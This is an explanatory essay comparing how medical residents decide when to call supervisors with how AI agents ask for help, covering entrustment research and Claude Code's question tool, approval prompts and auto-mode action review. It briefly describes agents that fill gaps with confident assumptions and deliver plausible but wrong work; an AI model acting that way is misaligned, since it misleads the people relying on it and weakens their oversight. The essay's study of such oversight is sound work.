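# Knowing when to call for help: AI agents compared with medical residents

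## Residents, supervisors and AI agents that can ask for help

A resident is a qualified doctor in specialist training who treats patients under supervision. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as editing code or using websites. Both work for someone who is responsible for the result, and both must sometimes decide whether to act on their own judgement or ask a person for help. Medical educators have long worried about this choice, and developers of AI agents now face a similar problem. A resident who asks for help too late can harm a patient, and one who asks about everything never learns to practise alone.

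### How residency works

In the United States, a new doctor typically spends three to seven years in residency, depending on the specialty. Residents examine patients, order tests, prescribe and operate under the supervision of a senior physician, the attending. US residency programmes are accredited by ACGME. Under its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), every doctor shares responsibility for the care, but the attending is ultimately accountable for it.

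The rulebook also defines three decreasing levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the attending is in the room for the key parts of the encounter or follows it live from elsewhere. Under indirect supervision, the attending is not watching but is immediately available to advise and can step in. Under oversight, the attending reviews the care afterward and gives feedback. First-year residents must start under direct supervision. Faculty then reduce supervision according to the resident's ability and the patient's condition, so a resident may work alone with one patient and under close supervision with the next.

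Supervision has many intermediate levels. *Delegation and supervision of trainees* (2021), guidance from the CMPA, which gives Canadian doctors legal help, distinguishes between a surgeon who is in the operating suite but has not scrubbed in, one elsewhere in the hospital, and one at home who can come in within a reasonable time. Medical educators also use a five-step scale. The trainee first watches, then acts with a supervisor in the room, then with one who can arrive within minutes, then with nobody at hand and a report afterwards, and finally supervises others.

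Supervisors usually hand over whole pieces of work. An entrustable professional activity is a piece of work that a supervisor can leave entirely to a trainee who has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. For example, managing a critically ill patient is an entrustable professional activity, whereas placing an intravenous line is a skill. *Integration of Entrustable Professional Activities with the Milestones for Emergency Medicine Residents* gives these examples and sets out eleven such activities for that specialty. Activities can be even larger, and in *Developing entrustable professional activities for family medicine training in South Africa*, educators ask whether a trainee can run a primary care clinic or a hospital's operating list. They expect to need 30 to 40 activities for a four-year programme.

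Entrustment is the supervisor's decision to let a trainee do a clinical task with less supervision. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, written for the training of hospital physicists, frames it as a question teachers already ask themselves, "Do I trust this learner to do that clinical task?" The answer depends on honesty and knowing when to seek help as well as technical skill. That trust applies only to the setting in which the trainee earned it. CMPA gives the example of a trainee who can readily put a breathing tube into a patient in the operating room but may lack the skills to do the same for someone struggling to breathe in the emergency department.

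At night, the attending has often gone home but can be reached by phone. *Page Me if You Need Me* (Loo, Puri and colleagues, 2012) describes this as probably the most common arrangement for overnight work. Arrangements differed among the five hospitals in *First-year residents' experiences of uncertainty in rural and urban emergency departments*. Only the one with the largest emergency department reliably had senior doctors on site around the clock, and some residents could get support only through remote consultation.

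A night call typically starts when a nurse notices a fever or falling blood pressure and rings the resident. On one Taiwanese ward, nurses recorded 847 such calls over 730 nights, with no more than seven in any one night, according to *Patient severity matters for night-shift workload for internal medicine residents in Taiwan*. The resident reads the chart, goes to the bedside if needed, and either deals with the problem or phones the attending. The resident tells the attending who the patient is and what has changed, reports the findings and, ideally, proposes a plan. The attending may agree, suggest something else, take over the decision or come in. ACGME requires programmes to set guidelines on when residents must contact their supervisors. The University of Florida's *Communication Policy* for its paediatric residents, for example, requires a call for events including changes to a do-not-resuscitate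 order and medical errors that have affected a patient's care.

### How an agent asks

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model reads the task and writes a request to use a tool, perhaps to open a file or run a command. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another request.

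An agent's tools can include a way to ask a person for help. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a question tool that it calls when it needs direction, such as which database to use for a new project. Each call can include up to four questions, each with two to four suggested answers, and developers can let the user type a different answer. The agent does nothing further until someone replies, however long that takes.

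A pause for approval may look much the same to the user, but it has a different cause. The agent requests an action, such as deleting a file, and the software checks the request against the user's settings. If the settings don't already allow the action, the software holds it until the user approves, edits or refuses it. The user may also give an explanation, which the agent then takes into account. The agent stops because a rule requires it, not because it has judged that it needs help. A hospital rule can similarly require a resident to phone about every new admission, however simple the case.

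An agent can also refuse to continue, which requires no special tool. It stops requesting actions, writes a message explaining why, and lets the person decide what to do next.

An agent's settings strongly affect how often it stops to ask. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second model reviews actions in the person's place and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the request. According to Anthropic, auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions explicitly rely on them. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic defends the change on the grounds that agents can work alone for longer and that the automatic check caught more dangerous commands in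 the company's tests than manual review did. An agent that seldom asks may therefore be doing what its settings encourage, so the number of questions it asks is weak evidence about its judgement.

### Asking, deferring and halting

Escalation means passing a question or decision to a person with more knowledge or authority. The word covers three acts that people often treat as the same thing.

Residents and AI agents may need to ask a clarifying question when information in a task is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, a resident told to restart a patient's usual medicines finds two lists that differ on a blood thinner, and phones to find out which is current. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests coding and database agents in similar situations. In one task, an agent must count the "quick pit stops"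 in a motor racing database without being told how short a stop must be to count as quick, and it cannot find the number by searching. Other tasks contain an ambiguity, such as which countries belong to the Middle East, or a contradiction, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones.

A resident or agent who defers leaves a decision to someone else, sometimes despite having all the facts and a preferred answer. A resident who has examined a frail patient and thinks surgery would do more harm than good may still leave that decision to the attending. An agent updating a program may find that the cleaner of two designs would break some older customers' software. It can recommend a design, but the choice belongs to whoever is accountable to those customers. An agent can use the same question tool to clarify or to defer, which is one reason the two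 are easily confused. When it asks which database to use, it is clarifying if the user has already picked one and forgot to mention it, but deferring if nobody has picked and the agent has a sensible candidate of its own.

Halting means stopping before or during a step because the step is risky or unauthorised. A resident about to insert a chest drain halts on seeing that the scan shows the collapsed lung on the left but the skin is marked on the right. An agent clearing disk space halts when it notices that its next command would also delete the only backups. Unlike asking a question, halting protects the patient or the data even if nobody responds. Developers build the same protection into the software around an agent. Anthropic explains that when a script runs Claude Code in manual mode, the software denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged a way to give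 it.

One call for help can combine all of these. The resident with the chest drain stops, asks whether someone has marked the wrong side, and may let the attending decide whether to go ahead that night. But these are separate abilities, and an agent that asks excellent questions about pit stops might still delete the backups.

### Over-asking and under-asking

Over-asking is calling for help when acting alone would have been better. Suppose a blood test at 2:30 in the morning shows a potassium level of 3.2 millimoles per litre in a stable patient. The usual lower limit is about 3.5, and a resident can ordinarily prescribe a supplement and repeat the test later. Residency Advisor's *Paging Mistakes at 3 a.m. That Make Attendings Lose Trust in You* lists a call about this case as a mistake. Residency Advisor is a commercial advice site, so the article illustrates the attitude but doesn't show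 how common it is. But the same potassium level in a patient with a dangerous heart rhythm could well justify waking someone.

Under-asking is acting alone when calling for help would have been better. For example, a patient's blood pressure keeps dropping despite two rounds of fluids, and the patient needs more oxygen every hour. The resident has a theory about the cause and wants to try a third treatment before calling anyone. But the attending might recognise a different illness, and even if the theory is right, the patient may soon need intensive care or an operation that the resident cannot arrange alone.

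Residents and attendings disagree about when a resident should call, even in serious cases. Loo and colleagues asked 79 residents and 35 attendings in one internal medicine programme about six night-time situations. When the situation was an unexpected collapsed lung that required a chest tube, 85% of attendings wanted a call, but only 31% of residents said they would make one. These are questionnaire answers, not observations of what residents did, and an attending's wish to be called doesn't prove that a call would have helped the patient. Still, a gap that large suggests that many residents would not have called when their supervisors thought they should.

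Agents, like residents, can ask for help too often or too rarely. Trinh and colleagues remark that an agent posing fifty questions per task would be slower than doing the work by hand. They also describe agents that fill a gap with a confident assumption and deliver something plausible but wrong. Even when the assumption turns out to be right, the agent has asked too little if it had no good reason to prefer its guess and a short question would have settled the matter. Similarly, a resident's reckless decision is still reckless if it turns out well. Tests that score only the finished code give a lucky guess the same credit as an answer the agent got by asking.

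### Why compare them

An attending cannot watch every resident all the time, and doing so would defeat the purpose of the training. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* (Wiese, Kilty and Bennett, 2018) reviews 90 papers on how trainees and senior doctors work together. Supervisors watch trainees work less often than they follow the work indirectly, by discussing the patient with the trainee, reading the records and sometimes rechecking the findings. Much of what an attending knows about a night's work therefore comes from what the resident chose to mention. This is one reason supervisors value trainees who recognise their limits and ask for help in time.

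People who supervise agents run into the same limit. They could approve every step, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that after enough requests, people tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that Claude Code was also working alone for longer. Reporting on that study, Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* puts the longest sessions at more than forty minutes and notes that experienced users were moving away from checking each action. The agent paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, so a good part of the checking already depends on the agent asking for help.

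Medical educators have begun to compare AI systems with trainees. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* argues that AI systems, like students, should earn trust task by task. For example, a chatbot may be suitable for practice at taking a patient's history but not as the only judge of how a student talks to patients. This argument concerns how people should grant trust, and it does not settle whether an AI system can recognise its own limits as a good resident does.

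The comparison has limits because residents mostly turn to someone more expert, while an agent often needs a fact or permission that only a person has. That person may know less about the work than the agent does. Trinh and colleagues cite the AI researcher Andrew Ng's point that some of what agents need exists only in people's heads. For example, even a very capable agent would have to ask how short a "quick pit stop" should be.

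Residents also have careers and reputations at stake. Wiese and colleagues report that residents worry they will lose trust, independence or a good evaluation if they make an ill-judged call, and that they want to see themselves as independent doctors. These concerns can keep residents from asking for help even when they know something is wrong. An agent has no career to protect, so its failure to ask must have another cause, such as its training or settings. Remedies that address a resident's fear of looking weak may therefore not work on an agent.

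A call for help can go wrong at several points. The discussion starts with how supervisors judge the caller, because much of what a caller risks by asking depends on that judgement. It then covers noticing that help is needed, deciding whether to call, and rules that remove that decision by requiring a call or a stop. Those topics are needed before considering whether researchers can measure over-asking and under-asking in models, and whether good habits carry over to situations absent from a model's training. The discussion ends with who answers the call, what that person knows, and whether an agent with a record of good calls should get more independence.

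## How asking for help affects a supervisor's trust

Supervising physicians commonly say that they give more independence to residents who know their limits and ask for help in time. If this is true, a resident who makes a well-judged call for help at night helps the patient and also earns more freedom later. Interviews with supervisors support the claim fairly consistently, but they are much weaker evidence of how much asking for help changes a supervisor's decision. Some supervisors also describe requests that made them trust a resident less.

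### What supervisors say they look for

*Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2008) reports a study of how supervisors in internal and emergency medicine decide whether a trainee can work alone. The researchers observed 88 members of hospital teaching teams for a total of 216 hours and briefly interviewed 65 people. They then held 36 longer interviews built around short video scenes. They used grounded theory, in which researchers derive categories from the observations and interviews instead of starting with a list.

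Supervisors weighed four things: the trainee's knowledge and skill, truthfulness, conscientiousness, and discernment of limits, which is the ability to recognise where one's own knowledge or skill ends. One clinician trusted a trainee because "when he doesn't know, he comes and asks". Supervisors judged much of this from the way trainees talked, so a resident's account of a patient also served as evidence about the resident.

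Supervisors have reason to care whether a resident will ask for help. In *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision*, ten Cate and Chen (2020) point out that a supervisor making an entrustment decision has to think ahead to moments when nobody will be there to watch or step in. Suppose two residents each face 100 problems over a month of nights. One can solve 95 of them alone but calls about only one of the other five. The other can solve only 90 but calls about nine of the other ten. If the attending solves every problem they call about, the more skilled resident leaves four problems mishandled and the less skilled resident leaves one.

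Those figures are invented, but they show why a supervisor might sensibly prefer the resident who knows less and asks more. That preference makes sense only if the resident calls about problems they can't solve. If the less skilled resident also asked for help with 30 of the 90 problems they could have solved alone, the attending would take 39 calls, most of them unnecessary.

Ten Cate and Chen combined 13 publications from ten studies that appeared between 2008 and 2018 to find out which qualities supervisors value. They identified five: capability, integrity, reliability, humility and agency, meaning a proactive attitude to work. Humility covers recognising one's limits, being willing to ask for help, taking feedback well and learning from mistakes. They cite eight of the ten studies in support of recognising limits and asking for help. Asking for help can also count as agency, because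 supervisors preferred trainees who asked for supervision early to those who waited until they were in trouble.

Eight out of ten is weaker evidence of broad agreement than it would be from ten independent studies. The authors picked the studies they thought had contributed most to the debate, and ten Cate had worked on some of them. Both authors had already proposed a similar framework, and Kennedy's four dimensions influenced how they arranged the final themes. The synthesis is still good evidence that supervisors in several specialties bring up help-seeking when researchers ask them about trust. However, the authors describe capability at the specific task, not help-seeking, as the primary condition for entrustment.

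In *Making prospective entrustment decisions* (2022), Daniel Schumacher and colleagues interviewed 23 faculty members who sat on committees for US medical students and residents. These committees decide how much supervision a trainee will need in future situations that the members cannot fully foresee. The researchers concluded that trainees' ability to know their limits and seek help was the foundation of the members' decisions. Yet most members also presumed that trainees were ready to progress, and commonly advanced them by default unless they saw warning signs. Members wanted reliable information about how trainees performed but often did not have it.

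Both findings can be true if asking for help affects the committee's decision only when a resident fails to do it. A resident who kept quiet about a deteriorating patient may give the committee a reason to hold them back, while one who called at the right moment ten times may have nothing about it in their file. It is also possible that members described how they think they ought to decide, but in practice approve nearly everyone. Interviews with the members cannot settle which explanation is right. Researchers would need to read the committees' files and check whether residents with poor records of asking for help got closer supervision.

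Schumacher and Martini report in *Key Factors in Clinical Competency Committee Members' Decisions Regarding Residents' Readiness* that committee members wanted to see trustworthiness before judging a resident ready to supervise others. The members also considered the resident's performance, experience and ability to lead a team, as well as circumstances outside the resident's control.

### What counts and rankings can show

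Help-seeking looks much less important when judged by how often doctors mention it. *How Do Supervising Physicians Decide to Entrust Residents With Unsupervised Tasks?* (Choo, Arora and colleagues, 2014) analysed interviews with 90 residents and attendings at the University of Chicago. The interviews took place in 2006, within a week of each doctor's last night on call in a general medicine rotation, and covered important decisions from that night. Of the 535 comments about trust, 170 concerned the trainee. The rest were about the supervisor, the task or the wider system, such as the workload. The comments about trainees break down as follows.

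| Subject of the comment | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 39 |
| Confidence or overconfidence | 29 |
| Leadership | 19 |
| Accountability | 18 |
| Familiarity or reputation | 18 |
| Recognition of limitations | 16 |
| Honesty | 13 |
| Communication | 12 |
| Planned specialty | 6 |

Recognition of limitations came up 16 times, which is 3% of all the comments and about 9% of those about trainees. Medical knowledge came up more than twice as often, and the participants also considered it the most important of the clinical skills. Some of the gap comes from how the researchers labelled the comments. They put one attending's complaint about residents who do not call under communication. Attendings also described overconfident residents as people who could not recognise their limits, but the researchers put those comments under confidence. The 16 mentions therefore understate how often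 the subject came up, though it is impossible to tell by how much from the published totals. The totals also combine residents' comments with attendings', so they do not reflect only what supervisors value.

In *When to trust our learners?*, Duijn, Welink and colleagues (2018) asked clinical teachers in Utrecht to rank the information they would need before letting a learner work without direct supervision. Eight taught medicine and nine taught veterinary medicine. Each group discussed an example, a lumbar puncture for the doctors and a caesarean section on a cow for the vets, and drew up a list of ideas. Each teacher then chose a top five, giving five points to the most important item and one to the least.

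The veterinary teachers gave four points to knowing that the learner "will ask for supervision in time", compared with 22 for their top item, the learner's theoretical knowledge of the task. The medical teachers also raised the subject, and one said they would really like to know that a learner understood when to call, but none of them put it in their top five. Their top item, whether the learner knows when the task is appropriate, got 31 of a possible 40 points.

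A slightly earlier ranking put knowing and keeping within one's own limits second, behind working in a scientifically grounded way, whereas the later one gave it no points. Wijnen-Meijer, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2013), in *Essential facets of competence that enable trust in medical graduates*, asked eight Dutch and eight German medical educators to score 25 qualities from one to five, using every score equally often. Only a third of the Dutch experts and fewer than a quarter of the German experts they approached took part, and the Germans agreed with each other only weakly about this quality, but the gap between the two rankings is still large.

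The difference probably comes largely from what the teachers were asked to consider. Duijn and colleagues started from a planned procedure, where it is natural to ask first whether the learner can do it. Wijnen-Meijer and colleagues asked about the qualities of a trainee in general, and their list did not include truthfulness or conscientiousness as separate items, which might otherwise have taken some of the top places. Knowing one's limits is also a broader quality than calling in time. Finally, the score counted only top-five choices, so timely calls would have scored zero even if all eight medical teachers had considered them essential but ranked them sixth.

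A more basic problem is that neither a count nor a ranking measures how much a supervisor's decision would change if the resident asked for help more or less wisely and everything else stayed the same. Car buyers seldom mention working brakes when they explain why they chose a model, but few would buy a car without them. Supervisors may treat asking for help the same way. If nearly every resident on a ward calls when they should, attendings will have little reason to mention it and will talk about knowledge, which varies more. They might still withdraw independence at once from the rare resident who does not call.

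Interviews collect the reasons people give, which may not be the reasons they acted on. An attending who liked a resident from the first day may later say, sincerely, that they trusted the resident for knowing their limits. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that memory may have affected the answers. They also found that many attendings formed an impression during the resident's first night on call and relied on it for the rest of the rotation. That impression could easily affect whether later questions seemed thoughtful or ignorant.

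Trust could also make residents more likely to ask for help. In Choo's interviews, residents said that an attending's approachability was the personal trait that most affected trust. A resident who feels trusted may find it easier to phone with a doubt. Asking and trust would then be correlated even if asking did not increase the supervisor's trust.

Supervisors also see only part of the behaviour they say they value. They know when a resident calls, but they usually find out about a call the resident should have made only if something goes wrong. Some of the Chicago attendings checked for this by looking up a patient's blood results before the ward round and waiting, without mentioning them, to see whether the resident would bring up a fall in haemoglobin, which can be a sign of bleeding. If the resident did not, one attending explained, "I'll get more involved." This account is more persuasive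 than a general statement about humility because it describes a check and what the attending does about the result. But the check tests thoroughness and knowledge as well as willingness to speak up, since a resident who says nothing may not have looked up the result or may not have seen its importance.

### Evidence from actual ratings

A few researchers have analyzed supervisors' ratings. *Assessing supervisor versus trainee viewpoints of entrustment through cognitive and affective lenses* (Gin, ten Cate and colleagues, 2024) examined 24,187 feedback notes about 552 students at one US medical school. Each note came with a score from one to four for how independently the student had worked. The researchers used a language model to help sort the notes by theme, then calculated which themes went with higher scores.

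In supervisors' notes, the theme most strongly linked to higher scores was a concise, thorough or well-organised oral presentation of the patient. When a note reflected this theme one standard deviation more strongly, the odds of a higher score were 37% greater. Effective communication with patients came next, at 29%. Help-seeking was not among the themes listed for supervisors. In the students' own notes, higher scores were linked to asking appropriate questions, but these could easily be questions to patients about their symptoms.

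These results are only weak evidence against the claim. The notes were about tasks that a supervisor had just watched, so students had little chance to show whether they would call for help when alone. The themes also accounted for only a third of the variation in the notes' content. And the students were less advanced than residents, who work whole nights during which they must decide when to phone.

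In *Relationship between epa level of supervision with their associated subcompetency milestone levels*, Mink, Carraccio and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of about 1,040 paediatric fellows, who have finished residency and are training in a subspecialty. Committees rated each fellow on 29 competencies and then judged how much supervision the fellow needed for six broad activities, such as leading a team. For each activity, the researchers averaged the fellow's ratings on the competencies that experts considered relevant to it. The correlation between this average and the supervision rating ranged from 0.59 to 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match.

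Mink and colleagues expected some competencies to matter more than others, but an average weighted to reflect this matched the supervision ratings no better than an unweighted one. This is some evidence against any theory in which a single quality drives entrustment. However, they did not report a separate result for help-seeking, and the same committee gave both the competency and supervision ratings at the same meeting. Members who thought well of a fellow may have rated that fellow higher on everything, which would hide the effect of any one competency.

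*Identifying gaps in the performance of pediatric trainees* compares residents whom programmes rated satisfactory with those they rated marginal or unsatisfactory. The widest gaps were in organising work and handing over patients in the first year, trustworthiness in the second, and ethical behaviour in the third. The authors do not single out help-seeking as a gap, though trustworthiness, as Kennedy and colleagues understand it, includes knowing one's limits.

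### When a request costs trust

Some attendings want to hear from a resident even when there is no emergency. One told Choo's interviewer that "if you're not calling to check in, then I don't trust your judgment". Another, unhappy with a resident's sense of responsibility, eventually told him to page every day to go through the patient list. A resident's silence leaves attendings like these unsure what is happening to their patients, so they supervise more closely.

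But supervisors can also hold a question against the person who asks it. *Factors influencing novice supervisors' trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training* (Al-Sulaiman, Heeneman and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 20 doctors in Saudi Arabia who had supervised for less than five years. One described a senior resident who asked a simple question about managing a patient. The supervisor thought the question was at the level of a second-year resident and "hesitated to trust him" afterwards. Other warning signs were overconfidence and a failure to see how serious a case was, so a resident could also lose these supervisors' trust by being too confident to ask for help.

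*Advanced practice nurses' and general practitioners' first experiences* describes nurses with additional training who take on some of the work of family doctors in Swiss primary care. One nurse said that the doctors need to see their nurse asking when unsure, but that asking about "every little thing" drives them crazy.

These reactions are easier to understand if a supervisor learns two things from a request for help: that the resident did not know what to do, and that the resident noticed. The supervisor does not expect a resident to know how to handle a hard problem, so a request about one mainly shows that the resident noticed, while a request about an easy problem mainly shows that the resident did not know. One of Choo's participants, explaining why they do not look over residents' shoulders, said that they would not phone a resident about a potassium level of 3 because they assume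 the resident will deal with it. A resident who phoned this attending about a similar level in a stable patient would undermine that assumption, but one who phoned about an unexpected collapsed lung would not.

If this is right, asking the same question should reduce a supervisor's trust more as a resident advances. *Residents' Experiences of Learning, Working, and Developing in Entrustable Professional Activity-Based Training* reports some signs of this. Once a committee had formally entrusted residents with an activity, they had to decide for themselves when they needed supervision. Several then felt that they had to justify asking for it in fairly straightforward cases. This is odd, because the committee's decision is supposed to reward knowing when to ask. The pressure to justify asking could also add to the fear of losing credibility that many trainees already have.

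The way a resident asks for help probably matters too. In the studies that ten Cate and Chen reviewed, supervisors liked trainees who offered a plan and saw problems coming. In *Trainee Autonomy and Supervision in the Modern Clinical Learning Environment*, faculty and trainees agreed that trainees gained autonomy by being open about uncertainty, and both groups valued trainees who could explain their reasoning. A resident who says "I think this is an infection and I've started antibiotics, but the blood pressure worries me" admits a limit but also shows considerable knowledge. If the same resident says only "the blood pressure is low, what should I do?", the attending has much less reason for confidence.

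This may also explain why attendings can value both confidence and doubt. Emergency physicians in *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine* were more willing to entrust residents who were assertive and confident in the first stages of care, and they took a poor oral presentation as a sign of poor clinical judgement. The attendings in Choo's study used confidence as a guide to ability but generally saw some uncertainty as a sign of maturity. A resident can show both by stating firmly what they know and saying clearly where they are unsure. This is hard to do in the middle of the night, and a resident who speaks hesitantly may get little credit for having asked at the right time.

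The effect of asking for help also depends on the supervisor. Sterkenburg, Barach and colleagues (2010), in *When Do Supervising Physicians Decide to Entrust Residents With Unsupervised Tasks?*, surveyed 32 attending anaesthetists and 31 residents in Utrecht about six critical tasks. The attendings disagreed about how much independence residents should have, particularly in the second, third and fourth years. One attending may therefore find a third-year resident's question sensible, while another thinks the resident should no longer need to ask it. New supervisors may be especially cautious, since some new supervisors in Saudi Arabia felt that their own reputation and career were at stake.

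### The same request from a man and a woman

Supervisors may also interpret a request differently depending on who makes it. El Galad, Sebok-Syer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Scores*, made two sets of videos from the same scripts, one with a woman playing the resident and one with a man. The 18 raters were emergency physicians in Canada and the United States who regularly supervise residents. In one scene, a nurse warns that a drug may be unsafe for the patient and the resident consults a pharmacist. In another, a social worker helps plan where a patient can go after leaving hospital.

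El Galad and colleagues repeatedly found that the physicians tended to treat the man's request for help as good judgement and the woman's as a gap in her knowledge. One physician wrote that the woman "required support from pharmacist" because of side effects she didn't know about, but said that the man had reached out appropriately when he felt the matter was beyond his expertise. Another described the woman as inexperienced and lacking knowledge but thought the man just wanted to double-check.

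The physicians described the man and the woman differently, but six of the seven ratings showed no statistically significant difference between them. The exception was leading a resuscitation, where the man scored lower. Some physicians criticised him for not taking charge, but described the guidance the woman received more neutrally. With only 18 raters, the study could have missed modest differences in the other scores, but it gives no evidence that asking for help lowered the woman's ratings.

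The difference in wording is also less certain than it looks. All the physicians saw the woman first and typed their comments into an online survey. About six months later, they watched the man and explained their ratings aloud in an interview. People tend to hedge and elaborate more when they talk than when they fill in a form, and this could by itself make the comments about the man sound gentler. The physicians had also already seen the same scenes by the time they watched the man. A better experiment would have half of them watch the man first and would collect every comment the same way.

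If the pattern is real, it could matter even when the scores are equal, because committees read written comments as well as scores. A committee member may think a resident who "required support" is less ready for independence than one who "recognised his limits", even though both did the same thing. This effect is plausible but untested, because the study did not follow the comments to a committee. The residents in the study also asked for help from a pharmacist and a social worker, whose expertise no doctor would expect to match. Physicians might judge a request to the attending more harshly.

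### What a direct test would look like

El Galad and colleagues changed the person asking and kept the request the same. To find out whether asking for help earns trust, researchers would have to keep the person the same and change the request. None of the studies described above does this. A brief search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, turned up no such experiment, though a more thorough search might.

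The experiment would not be difficult to set up. Researchers could film a resident caring for a patient whose blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment, and the same resident caring for a stable patient with a slightly low potassium level. They would film each scene twice, once with the resident phoning the attending and once with the resident carrying on alone. Each supervisor would watch one version, chosen at random, and say how closely they would supervise this resident with the next patient. The patients would have to do equally well in every version, or supervisors might judge the resident by the patient's outcome.

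If supervisors reward residents simply for asking for help, the phone call should raise trust in both scenes. If they reward residents for recognizing their limits, the call should raise trust when the blood pressure is falling, but leave it unchanged or lower it when the potassium is slightly off. The interviews suggest that supervisors reward recognizing limits. But what supervisors say about a video could still differ from what they do on a ward with a resident they know.

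*Pediatrics Milestones*, the US scheme for rating paediatric residents, includes a competency for awareness of one's limitations that leads to appropriate help-seeking. Researchers could use training programmes' existing records to check whether residents who score well on it early in training later get more independence than equally knowledgeable and skilled residents who score lower. Ideally, different people would rate help-seeking and decide on independence, so that one supervisor's liking for a resident could not affect both.

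Even a clear link between asking for help and being given independence would not show whether supervisors are right to trust residents who ask. Sterkenburg and colleagues called in 2010 for research on how entrustment decisions relate to patient outcomes, but none of the studies above relates trust based on help-seeking to those outcomes. A simple comparison of patients would be misleading, because attendings may give the sickest patients to the residents they trust most. Those patients could then do worse even if their residents made better decisions about when to call. Researchers would need to compare patients who were equally ill when the resident first saw them, and to record the calls residents should have made as well as the ones they did.

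## Noticing that help is needed

A resident can call for help only after noticing that something is wrong, and knowing their general strengths and weaknesses does not guarantee that they will notice. Suppose a resident says, truthfully, that they handle pneumonia well and heart rhythm problems badly. The attending can use this to decide which patients to watch closely. Then one night a patient who seems to have pneumonia gets worse despite antibiotics, because the real problem is a blood clot in the lung. The resident has to notice that this case doesn't fit, even though it looks like the kind they usually get right.

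Psychologists measure these abilities separately. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, distinguish calibration, which is how closely someone's confidence matches how often they are right, from resolution, which is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A doctor who is 90% sure of every diagnosis, and right about 90% of them, has perfect calibration but no resolution, because they are just as sure of the wrong diagnoses as of the right ones. Another doctor is also right 90% of the time, but is 60% sure of the correct diagnoses and 40% sure of the wrong ones. This doctor is badly underconfident, but could tell exactly which patients to call for help with.

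Noticing trouble at night depends mostly on resolution, while calibration matters more for deciding how much doubt justifies a call. Fraundorf and colleagues think that doctors need both and that researchers have not yet compared the two properly.

### How well doctors judge their own ability

Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues reviewed studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an outside measure, such as an exam, a supervisor's rating or a simulated patient (*Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, 2006). They screened 725 articles and kept 17, which contained 20 comparisons. Thirteen of these showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one, and the other seven showed a positive relationship.

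In one of the studies, 93 US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rated their confidence in injecting a knee joint, and observers scored them on a simulated knee. The more confident participants scored slightly lower (a correlation of −0.25). In another, 30 first-year doctors in Australia rated their confidence in routine procedures, then performed them in front of examiners. Their scores were significantly lower than their self-ratings on all seven parts of the test.

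The doctors who most need help may be the worst at judging their own ability. Among 311 family medicine residents, those who scored in the bottom quarter on an exam were poor at predicting their scores. Fraundorf and colleagues explain this with the example of an algebra student who has learned a wrong rule. The student gets the wrong answer, checks it with the same rule and finds no mistake.

The evidence is weaker than the count of thirteen to seven suggests. The count gives a study of 12 residents the same weight as one of 414 specialists, and Davis and colleagues found flaws in the methods of many of the studies. One of the seven positive results is from a study of 55 Canadian primary care doctors in which those who considered themselves more sensitive to patients' emotions were significantly less accurate at diagnosing distress. However, Fraundorf and colleagues cite this review and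 an older one as evidence that doctors' self-assessments predict their performance, though only weakly to moderately.

The main problem with applying these studies to a night call is that none of them had doctors signal trouble while they were still working on a case. Doctors instead forecast a test result, rated their past performance or general skill, or listed what they needed to learn. In the closest study, 12 residents filled in a checklist about a patient encounter they had just finished. They broadly agreed with the faculty about their overall performance but did not agree on any of the 17 specific items. This is discouraging evidence about residents' awareness of particular errors, but 12 people are too few to settle the matter.

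### Noticing errors during a task

Eva and Regehr argued in *Knowing When to Look It Up* (2007) that researchers had defined self-assessment too narrowly. In their experiments, people answered general knowledge questions and could pass on any they felt unsure about. Afterwards, they had to give their best guess at the questions they had passed on. They took longer over answers that turned out to be wrong, and they tended to pass on questions they would have got wrong. But their predictions of how many questions they would get right overall had little to do with their scores.

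The compulsory guess at the end shows whether participants noticed which questions they were likely to get wrong. Someone who passes on half the questions at random may look cautious, but their guesses will be right as often as their other answers. Fraundorf and colleagues describe similar experiments by the psychologists Koriat and Goldsmith, in which participants lost money for wrong answers but not for withheld ones. Participants again mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong.

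The same pattern appeared in a higher-stakes test, the Canadian medical licensing exam, which students typically take at the end of medical school. In one sitting, 3,597 candidates spent an average of 68 seconds on questions they got wrong and 57 seconds on questions they got right. They flagged 10% of their wrong answers for a second look, compared with 5.8% of their right ones. They also changed 24% of their initially wrong answers and 8.4% of their initially right ones.

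These differences are reliable, but they would be a poor signal that help is needed. Candidates left nine out of ten wrong answers unflagged, though some may have had doubts they didn't flag. Hard questions also take longer, so a slow answer may reflect the question's difficulty rather than a sense of being wrong. All three differences were smaller among the weakest candidates, so in-the-moment awareness has the same drawback as general self-assessment. The drawback is milder here, since even the weakest candidates flagged more of their wrong answers than their right ones.

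An exam also tells candidates when to make a judgement, but on a ward or in an operating room nobody announces that the next decision is a hard one. Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010), in *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, studied how surgeons deal with this. They interviewed 28 surgeons from several specialties for an hour each, and watched five liver, pancreas and bile duct surgeons for 147 hours across 29 operations. Experienced surgeons do much of an operation automatically. The researchers use "slowing down" to mean switching to deliberate, effortful attention when something unusual or complicated comes up.

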